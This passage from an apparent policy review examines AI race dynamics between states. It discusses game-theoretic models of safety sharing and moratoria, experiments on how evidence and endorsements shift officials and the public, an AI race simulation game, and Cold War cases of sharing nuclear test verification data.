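Races for a new technology often involve many risky trials, and the eventual loser can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. As the loser's share rises, the race becomes more dangerous under all three information conditions, because a state's caution slows only that state while its rival gets part of the benefit. In the example of two equal states with η = 1 and m = 10, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the safety level each chooses from 0.2 to 0.1.

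This result concerns sharing the burden of safety. The paper does not model rivals who share safety knowledge, but its equations can be adapted to cover them. Suppose that shared research halves the speed lost to safety, so that performance is x − s/2. For two states 0.5 apart, with η = 1 and m = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 58% to 17%. If the same research also lets the laggard catch up completely, the chance is 60%, slightly higher than without sharing. These numbers depend on the example, but they illustrate the worry about capability spillover, which can cancel the benefit of shared safety research if it closes the gap.

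In an earlier draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed to another benefit of such work. Their model assumes that states know how well their precautions work. Risk-averse states that are unsure of this will invest less in safety. An outside institute that established which precautions work could therefore make a race safer without revealing who was ahead.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

The models so far cover a single choice, so no state can reward or punish another for what it did earlier. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race over many rounds, in which rivals can make a deal and enforce it themselves. The leader starts with more technical knowledge than the laggard. In each round, each side decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both sides. At some unknown point, one more discovery turns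 out to be "transformative AI", which brings lasting benefits to whoever finds it first and lasting harm to the other.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, the leader hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently. The leader can be certain of reaching transformative AI first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of useful technology for free. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader tries new designs and the laggard adopts designs that have already worked.

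The leader keeps to the deal because the laggard could start racing again, so the size of the gap between them matters. For one set of values, Stafford and Trager found that the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it has so little to fear from the laggard that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

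The leader is willing to share only when the stakes are high. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's cost from 4 to 1, the leader would not share at any gap, because losing the race was no longer bad enough. The outcome also depends on how much profit ordinary AI discoveries bring. If they bring little, a laggard that is far enough behind either gives up by itself or accepts a deal, but if they bring too much, both sides race whatever the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of similar races, also found that a weak laggard, or one only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

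The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single payment up front fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail, because the leader keeps learning while the laggard does not, and the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing shortly before it happens. The leader foresees that and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so they never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard's position does not deteriorate. Sharing succeeds where payments fail mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. For some other parameter values, the reverse is true.

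The deal can hold even when one side cannot see everything the other does. In one version of the model, the laggard can research in secret, and the deal still holds if accidents are likely or harmful enough, or if transformative AI is distant, because cheating then brings little reward. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one every few rounds. This can also work, but a leader that finds nothing new for a long time may run out of discoveries to share. The laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, so bad luck can end the deal. An outside body that both sides trusted to inspect the leader's laboratories could prevent this.

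Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The AI bargain would be harder to accept, because the laggard must agree in advance to lose the race for the most important technology and live with the consequences. The game ends when the leader succeeds, so the model does not cover how the leader would then treat the laggard. The bargain also conflicts with export controls, since it relies on the leader passing technology to its rival. Stafford and Trager do not specify how the parties would measure a "discovery", and without a measure nobody can tell whether two real countries are the right distance apart in the race.

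### When self-interest favours stopping

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence, which they define as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. In their model, each state either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with no chance if it wins after pausing.

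The main quantity is C, the harm from losing control of such a system, measured relative to the value of a safe win. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Armstrong and colleagues had set the value of a disaster at 0, no worse than a bitter enemy's success, which makes racing look more attractive than it would to a government that feared extinction.

A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

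C ≥ (W/(1 − s))·(1 − e^(−B))·(1 − P) − 1

and it prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s))·(e^B − 1)·(1 − P) − 1

Here s is the safety of racing, which is 0.85. P is the state's chance of winning if both pause. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. B is the speed gained by racing and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology.

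For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, which the paper calls "Preemption". Above 8.9, both pause, whatever they expect of each other. Between the thresholds, in what the paper calls "Trust", each state does what it expects the other to do. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

In the Trust range, a government needs information about its rival's intentions more than about its capabilities. Scholars disagree about whether the real race falls in this range. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it does, because the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so reassurance is useless. According to Roussel and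 colleagues, the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) allows for both possibilities and includes states' beliefs about costs and timing. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adding shared risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

Suppose that scientists convince both governments to raise their estimate of C from 1 to 2. In the example of two equal states, a race was certain at the lower estimate. At the higher one, a pause is possible, but only if each government believes that the other will pause. If the scientists convince only one government, both still race. The unconvinced government races regardless, and the convinced one then races too, because it would need a C of 8.9 to stop alone.

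A gap between the states makes it possible for one to pause alone, but may not lead both to pause. When C is 2 for both states and one would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. The paper calls this "Subversion". Stafford and Trager's sharing bargain might help prevent it by giving the laggard something to lose.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but a government can set up an institute and keep racing. Applying the model requires knowing how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be, and no poll measures that. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing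 superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Readers can check the algebra regardless of the authors' motives, but they have to trust the authors more on the choice of evidence.

### Newcomers who race and newcomers who inform

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about larger numbers of teams concerns those that build AI. A safety institute in a country without frontier models, a panel of scientists or a company already in the race can join talks without adding a competitor. A state that joins and then uses what it learns to start its own frontier programme adds one, and most of the models suggest that this would raise the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed.

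Newcomers who only inform can still do harm if they reveal that the two sides in a decisive race are nearly level. Their warnings about danger encourage restraint if both sides believe them, and their safety methods help if they do not close the gap between the sides. This advice is hard to follow when the different kinds of information come together, as they often do. Britain's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was a warning about the danger of such models, but it also gave rival governments a measure of American strength.

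Most of the models also reduce the race to two states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends this as consistent with the competition between the United States and China, but concedes that companies and smaller states may matter. American companies race each other as well as Chinese ones, so an agreement that satisfied Washington and Beijing would leave some of the pressure to race in place. The two states also may not be racing for the same thing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the most valuable thing an outsider could tell Washington might be that China is not racing it to superintelligence.

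Another common assumption is that there is one prize and the winner keeps it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, relaxed this assumption for companies, using the Armstrong model with public capabilities. With η = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader normally chooses a safety level of 0.4. If every company has pledged to give half of any prize to causes that all of them value 80% as much as winning the money themselves, the leader chooses 0.72, because it loses less by coming second. States could in principle make similar pledges, but a winner with overwhelming power could break its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the fear behind this problem, which is that one state may gain a decisive advantage and use it to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival does not know whether the state would do this, and testing the state's AI models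 would not settle the question.

The least realistic assumption may be that competitors know the basic facts of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know and agree on how decisive the race is. They acknowledge that a state might cut corners if it thinks its rival sees the race as highly decisive, even if it doesn't share that view. Exaggerated claims about fast and certain progress could therefore raise the risk by themselves, and neutral scientists could help by correcting them.

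Companies also keep their strongest systems private for some time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this delay by letting rivals observe each other's internal capabilities only after deployment. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A firm cannot reward a competitor's restraint without observing it, so openness has a benefit that the single-choice models miss.

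In nearly all of these models, competitors know how safe their own work is. OpenAI did not know this before the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that overestimates its own safety will take more risk than it intends, even if it has no rivals. An outside tester who finds a flaw in its precautions can reduce the danger by reporting it to that company alone, without revealing to anyone else who is ahead.

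## Experiments and simulation games: does outside information change decisions?

Experiments can test how people respond to a warning, whereas modelers may simply assume that a government believes it and acts on it. The most convincing experiments give information to a randomly chosen group and withhold it from others, so that any later difference between the groups comes from either the information or chance. Nobody can run such an experiment on the governments of the United States and China, so researchers have studied mayors and members of the public, and have watched people play out an AI race as a game.

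### Brazilian mayors and foreign evidence

Some of the strongest evidence on officials comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). The first involved 764 officials, most of them mayors. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then told them the location and sample size, but not the result, of one randomly chosen study of such a programme in Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. Officials could buy the result with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Some received the result free, so the researchers could also see how less curious officials reacted.

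Officials who learned a study's result moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. For example, a mayor who expected a gain of 10 points and read that a study found 4 might then expect 7. Officials gave more weight to larger studies and, on average, did not favour findings that agreed with their earlier views. All the evidence came from abroad, and officials gave no extra weight to studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade a government with foreign findings, but the experiment measured beliefs only minutes after officials read the result.

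The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute talk on evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited attended. The researchers surveyed municipal staff 15 to 24 months later. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% used such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitations changed policy in only about 4 of every 100 invited municipalities.

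Hjort and colleagues considered whether the talk had merely reminded mayors to collect taxes. This is less likely because attendance did not affect the use of another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying. However, they could not rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well.

Reminder letters are cheap, and a Brazilian mayor has considerable power to introduce them. Delaying a frontier model would cost a company a great deal and would probably provoke organised opposition. The mayors also heard the evidence at an event run by an association they trusted, and the researchers caution that other messengers might be received differently. The closest parallel in AI would be a small technical change, such as a safety institute adopting a better test designed by a foreign institute.

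### Whose endorsement persuades the public

National leaders usually need support at home, and an international body's endorsement of a policy may affect that support. Much of the experimental research on such endorsements concerns war. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in East Timor. Endorsement by an international institution raised support for the intervention among people who valued that institution and among people who lacked confidence in the president.

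Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, measured how much the choice of institution matters. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans read a made-up news article about a massacre of civilians abroad and a US government plan to send troops. When NATO endorsed the plan and the United Nations Security Council did not, support was 26 percentage points higher than when both opposed it. Adding the Security Council's endorsement to NATO's raised support by only 4 more points, which could have been chance. These figures compare endorsement with opposition, so an endorsement from a body that would otherwise have stayed silent might have a smaller effect.

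Chu argues that people respond to institutions that represent a group they belong to. In a smaller survey, NATO's endorsement raised support by about 23 points among Americans who felt close to its member countries and by 7 points among the rest, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In Egypt, the Arab League had a significant effect, but NATO and the Security Council did not. When asked to choose, British members of parliament preferred an intervention backed only by NATO to one backed only by the Security Council.

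An endorsement could persuade people by telling them something about a policy's consequences. To test this, Chu told some respondents how many lives the operation would save and what it would cost. NATO's effect was about 27 points among those who had these figures and 26 points among those who did not. The endorsement therefore persuaded people in some way other than by supplying missing facts about costs. Part of its effect seems to have come from people's concern for their country's reputation. An AI body could likewise win public support for a policy without teaching the public more about the risks.

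If these results carry over to AI, a warning from British or Japanese testers would persuade Americans more than one from a United Nations panel, and a warning from a group of American allies might have little effect in China. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China whose results fit this expectation. On AI, respondents in each country trusted their own government most and the rival's government least.

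### Acting when other countries do not

Governments often say they will accept costly rules only if others do too. Researchers studying climate policy have had many chances to test whether the public agrees. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed a survey of the United States and 12 European countries in which 79% of respondents wanted action on climate change even if other countries did less. In another survey, of 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, including 96% in China.

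Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels by various amounts. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. It did not fall if other countries burned more, because about as many respondents wanted to compensate by burning less as wanted to burn more too.

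The sample came from an online marketplace for small jobs and leaned Democratic, although the pattern was similar among Republicans. Every respondent answered all five versions of the question, which may have encouraged consistent answers. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) reports survey experiments in China and the United States in which other countries' behaviour did affect support for climate policy, but only in some circumstances.

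Governments' promises to each other can also influence public opinion abroad. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries for *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*. Only unconditional pledges by a government increased support for ambitious climate policy in other countries. If the same is true of AI, a promise to slow down "if the other side does" would do little to increase support for slowing down among the other side's public.

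Tingley and Tomz also found considerable support among Americans for using economic sanctions and public criticism to punish countries that did not do their share, especially those that broke a treaty. A formal agreement could therefore make punishment more credible even if it did not change what people wanted their own country to do.

These results on climate change could reverse for AI. Many people believe that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage over other countries, whereas burning more coal does not give a country such an advantage. Someone who supports unilateral emissions cuts might oppose a unilateral slowdown in AI development.

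### Public opinion on AI agreements

Two large studies have tested which kinds of AI rules people prefer. Both used conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between pairs of imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Japan and India in 2024. It asked about hypothetical agreements among 40, 80, 120 or 160 countries. Respondents strongly preferred broad participation and also favoured enforcement. In every country they preferred agreements drafted under UN leadership. That preference is in some tension with Chu's finding that the Security Council adds little to NATO's influence, but people may want a different body to write AI rules than to approve a war.

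The experiment shows that people prefer broad participation when it doesn't weaken an agreement's other terms. The features varied independently, so an agreement among 160 countries was as likely to include global enforcement as one among 40. In real negotiations, adding countries may weaken the terms everyone will accept, as Downs and his co-authors argued, so the finding is less helpful to diplomats than it looks.

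In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, offering national rules as an alternative to international ones. Overall, respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They also preferred international to national rules, but this preference was only about a quarter as strong. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so international regulation appealed least to people in the two countries whose participation matters most.

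Neither study gave respondents the argument that a rival will not stop. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes an early randomised test of a similar argument. Some Americans read that their country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read one of two warnings that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, the first quoting Elon Musk and the second quoting Stephen Hawking with an appeal to common humanity. The call to stay ahead and the Hawking warning had little effect, but agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27% lower among those who read the Musk warning. None of the messages clearly increased support for cooperating with China, perhaps because many respondents saw no conflict between cooperating and building up military AI.

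Later polls have put the argument to Americans more directly, though without random assignment. In a partisan poll by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The poll had no comparison group, and respondents may have guessed what the pollster wanted when they were asked the same question again. In the same poll, 74% did not trust China to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

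Even so, most Americans seem willing to accept some loss of competitiveness. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority of voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2025) found that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation but still favoured five proposed AI regulations and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

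People can want to beat China and still trust an international body. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to run very capable systems, respondents favoured multinational and public-private partnerships over the US government or private firms. But the most common answer was "none of the above", so many people may not have a settled view that a government could rely on in negotiations.

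Some opinions behind the race argument rest on doubtful facts. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey (2026), more Americans in both parties thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was, and only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats put the United States ahead. Accurate information about who leads might weaken the case for racing, and a randomised experiment could test this cheaply.

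Public opinion may not be the main obstacle in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the race with China to resist regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". Lundgren and Tallberg judge that American policy, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, fits public preferences worse than the European or Chinese approach, even among Americans. They also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs put less weight on safety than other respondents. Those people are probably closer to the officials who make decisions.

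### Playing out an AI race

Unlike survey respondents, players in a simulation game can bargain, bluff and react to each other. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in the late 2010s, teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, every team chooses policies and research projects without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. A facilitator then decides the results.

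*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Half of the 38 groups that arranged a game for their own members were university classes, training courses or student groups. Others came from AI companies, insurers and think tanks. The paper's list of group types has no category for governments. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

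Theft was among the most common events. Teams stole the trained parameters of rivals' models, or the methods behind them, and the success of a secret project often depended on whether its owners could keep hackers out. Teams also deceived each other. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before safety research is complete, but secretly keeps advancing them. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how much safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves.

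The American and Chinese teams tended to negotiate seriously only near the end of the game, when time pressure made it hard to find terms that satisfied both. Some teams broke the resulting agreements within minutes. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on rigorous verification. Governments that acted firmly on safety at the start sometimes let that work lapse as they turned to other goals.

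In early, loosely structured versions of the game, the designers tried adding other teams. Those that neither developed advanced AI nor governed its developers had few options and seldom changed the outcome much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to believe that informing or lobbying powerful actors is not enough to change how they behave.

This evidence is weak because the facilitators decided what each action achieved. If they expected a small country's warning to have little effect, it would have had little in the game. The later version tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power, but not its reputation for accurate testing, which may be the main thing a safety institute has to offer.

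The game's design also partly explains other findings. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments often fell behind. The game also allows secret actions and includes a score for cyber power, both of which encourage espionage. Players know that the game will soon end, so they have much less reason to fear the later punishment that sustains agreements in Stafford and Trager's model.

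The way the evidence was collected adds further uncertainty. The three facilitators had helped create the game, and they wrote the paper with a fourth researcher, who led the gathering of their recollections. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so the paper describes recurring patterns without giving exact frequencies. Games like these are good at revealing moves that planners have overlooked, but they cannot show how likely Washington or Beijing is to make them. A more informative design would run the same scenario many times and add a team of independent testers to a randomly chosen half of the games.

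### The weakest link between information and policy

The Brazilian experiments provide evidence that information changes beliefs and that those beliefs change policy, but only for a cheap local measure. The randomised studies of AI described here all concern the public, and most of them measure which rules people already prefer, not whether new evidence changes their minds. There is stronger evidence that endorsements and other countries' behaviour have an influence, but it comes from experiments about war and climate change.

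The least certain step is getting from belief to a costly national decision. A senator may believe a foreign institute's warning and still vote against delaying a model because a company in their state would lose money. Researchers could study this step by sending a real test result to randomly chosen legislators, varying whether it came from an ally, a rival or a neutral body, and comparing how they later voted.

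## Historical cases: how rivals have shared safety information

Nobody has run that experiment on legislators, but something similar happened in Washington in August 1986. Members of the House of Representatives walked past a display about American scientists working near the main Soviet test site on their way to vote on a halt to nuclear tests. Cases like this involve real governments and consequential decisions, which the experiments could not include. But they have no comparison group, so each result needs to be checked against other possible causes.

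### An environmental group near the Soviet test site

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States had long argued that it could not verify that the Soviet Union was obeying a complete ban. Seismometers, which record earthquakes, also pick up underground explosions, but they detect small ones much better from nearby, and the United States had none in the Soviet Union.

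In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan declined. That October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, told an American colleague that Moscow would let a foreign group place seismometers around its test site in Kazakhstan, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). A new participant, the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), took up the offer. One of its physicists, Thomas Cochran, proposed joint stations at a Moscow workshop in May 1986, and Velikhov signed an agreement for the Soviet Academy of Sciences within a week. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and opened the first station on July 9, according to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987).

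The participants disagree about how much Velikhov risked. Cochran wrote that Velikhov obtained government approval before signing. Christopher Paine, a congressional staffer who worked on the test ban, says in the *Christopher Paine Oral History* of Columbia University's AC4 that Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo. Either way, the party leadership soon saw that the project was useful publicity. Its resolution *On building seismic stations* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986), dated the day the first station opened, endorsed the agreement and ordered a newspaper interview with Velikhov and a television report from one of the stations.

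The stations recorded how seismic waves travel through the rock around the test site. American scientists needed this information to estimate the size of Soviet explosions. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted that the stations shut down around each test. A military official flew in to seal the instruments, and by April they had been off for about half the time. But Soviet officials had to tell the team when to switch them off, so a private American group began receiving advance notice of tests that Moscow had never before announced.

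The American government was less welcoming. According to Cochran, it limited the Soviet seismologists' visas to seven days and would not let them visit the matching sites in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test. They did not visit the sites until 1988.

Paine had set up the display for the House vote to show members that on-site verification was possible. The House voted 234–155 for a one-year halt to tests above 1 kiloton, provided that the Soviets accepted on-site monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *House OKs Atom Test Moratorium*, 1986). The stations probably helped by making that condition look realistic. However, the House had already voted 268–148 for test-ban talks three months before the NRDC's agreement (Los Angeles Times, *House Urges Ratification of Nuclear Test Pacts*). Some members also had other reasons for supporting a halt. Richard Gephardt, for example, argued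 that it would preserve an American lead in weapon accuracy. In 1987, when months of data from the stations were available, a similar measure passed 234–187, with the same number of votes in favor even though an election had replaced some members (Los Angeles Times, *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*).

Congress did not force a halt to US nuclear testing until October 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia and France had stopped testing. The end of the Cold War explains Congress's decision better than the seismic monitoring does.

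Van der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The Politics of Verification* that verification had never been the main obstacle to limiting nuclear tests. Since 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union had observed a limit of 150 kilotons per test. American estimates of Soviet tests were uncertain by a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a true 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300. Defense officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or lower, and an equal chance of registering above 600, so the Soviet Union could not rely on the error to hide a violation. The rock under Nevada also absorbs more seismic energy than the rock under Kazakhstan, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. The American government corrected for only about half of this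 difference and accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations until 1990.

Paine had campaigned for a test ban and worked for the NRDC by the time he wrote this, but a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found no technical basis for the accusations. Better information was available throughout the dispute, but the administration, which wanted to keep testing, chose the less accurate interpretation.

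The project had a clearer effect on later seismic cooperation. After the Soviets accepted private seismologists, a group of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy in 1988 to install permanent stations, and later plans called for about 20. A 1989 article in Physics Today reported that some officials saw independent scientists as scouts who explore technical areas that government experts can move into later.

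The same contacts produced intelligence that satellites could not. In 1987 Velikhov took American legislators, their staff and journalists to a Siberian radar that Washington said violated a missile-defence treaty. The visitors found that the treaty prohibited the radar's location, but that the radar was unsuited to directing a battle (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, 2026). Paine then briefed CIA analysts. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government began tearing the radar down.

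### Twenty years of exchanging earthquake data

In 1976 Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons but had good seismologists, persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to create a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for monitoring a test ban. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes this as a way to make partial progress while the superpowers disagreed about whether a ban could be verified. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two Swedish researchers had concluded after an expert meeting in 1973 that occasional meetings would achieve nothing, and that experts needed a continuous process with a mandate from governments. Soviet experts did not attend the first session, but by the following summer scientists from 27 countries in both blocs had taken part.

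The Group began with the least sensitive data. Stations reported only a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, over the telex network that weather services used. Other countries could then request the full recording of an event that interested them. Most signals came from earthquakes, so taking part revealed little about any country's weapons.

In the first large trial, in 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent data to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. A second, in 1991, added a centre in Canberra and digital recordings. The third began in 1995 with 60 countries and ran until the organisation preparing to enforce a test-ban treaty could take over. These figures come from *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* by Dahlman (2013), who chaired the Group from 1983. He adds that governments did not regard the work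 as a commitment to negotiate, which probably made it easier for them to join. The Group kept meeting after President Carter broke off test-ban talks in 1980, and it had only two chairmen in 20 years.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996, and its seismic network is based on a design the Group had presented in 1978. Negotiations began 16 years after that presentation. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that they began because of a political opening, and that negotiators could use it quickly because they had a tested system. Console, Dahlman, Ringdal and Mykkeltveit all served in the Group and may overrate its influence, but the dates support this modest claim. The treaty is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Von Hippel and colleagues judge that every nuclear-armed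 state except North Korea has nonetheless complied with it since 1998, but both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests.

Some smaller states also had their own evidence. In 1968 Norway and the United States agreed to build a large field of seismometers in Norway, where the geology is good for recording Soviet tests. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the sizes of past explosions, and scientists could compare four of them with Norwegian measurements. All four matched to within 30%, the accuracy that American officials had claimed for their preferred method. This case fits Fey and Ramsay's finding that a go-between needs an independent source of information.

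The treaty's organisation distributes data but leaves each member state to judge whether a suspicious event was a violation. This keeps the technical staff out of political disputes, but a country without experts has to rely on someone else's judgement.

### What the rivals told each other directly

Rivals have sometimes exchanged safety information without a third party. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to fit all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands with "permissive links", locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation (*Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, White House, 1962). The United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.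 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them publicly at a conference in December 1962.

The effect of this disclosure is unclear. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, but its leaders had reasons to want tight control over their weapons whatever the Americans told them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that, because of capability spillover, it may be safer to begin cooperation on AI with risk management protocols or incident reporting than with technical help.

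In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each superpower measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Reagan administration wanted to demonstrate a method that used a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable at a speed that indicates the size of the explosion. In Nevada the cables gave 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the limit that the United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking. Soviet media reported that distant seismometers had given 140 kilotons. American officials said the test was within the limit, which was plausible given the cable method's margin of error.

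Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as cooperation that helped arms control. In 1990 the US Senate did approve two treaties from the 1970s, after negotiators had added new verification rules. But in the Columbia University AC4 interview, Paine describes the experiment as the administration's attempt to take the initiative from private scientists, and almost as collusion between two weapons establishments that wanted to keep testing. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, partly supported this view in 1988 when he wrote that opponents of a test ban liked the cable method because it was useless for monitoring one. The method needs a hole beside a planned explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test.

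Paine's interviewer replied that the visits also built relationships between the two countries' weapons scientists, which helped later agreements. Both may be right, since the two governments learned more about each other's tests and the United States kept testing for four more years. Leaving out third parties also restricted who could use the results. According to van der Vink and Paine, the American government refused to release the Soviet explosion data, although the Soviet Union had agreed to publication. The former American ambassador to the talks said that the two countries had not reached an agreement on release.

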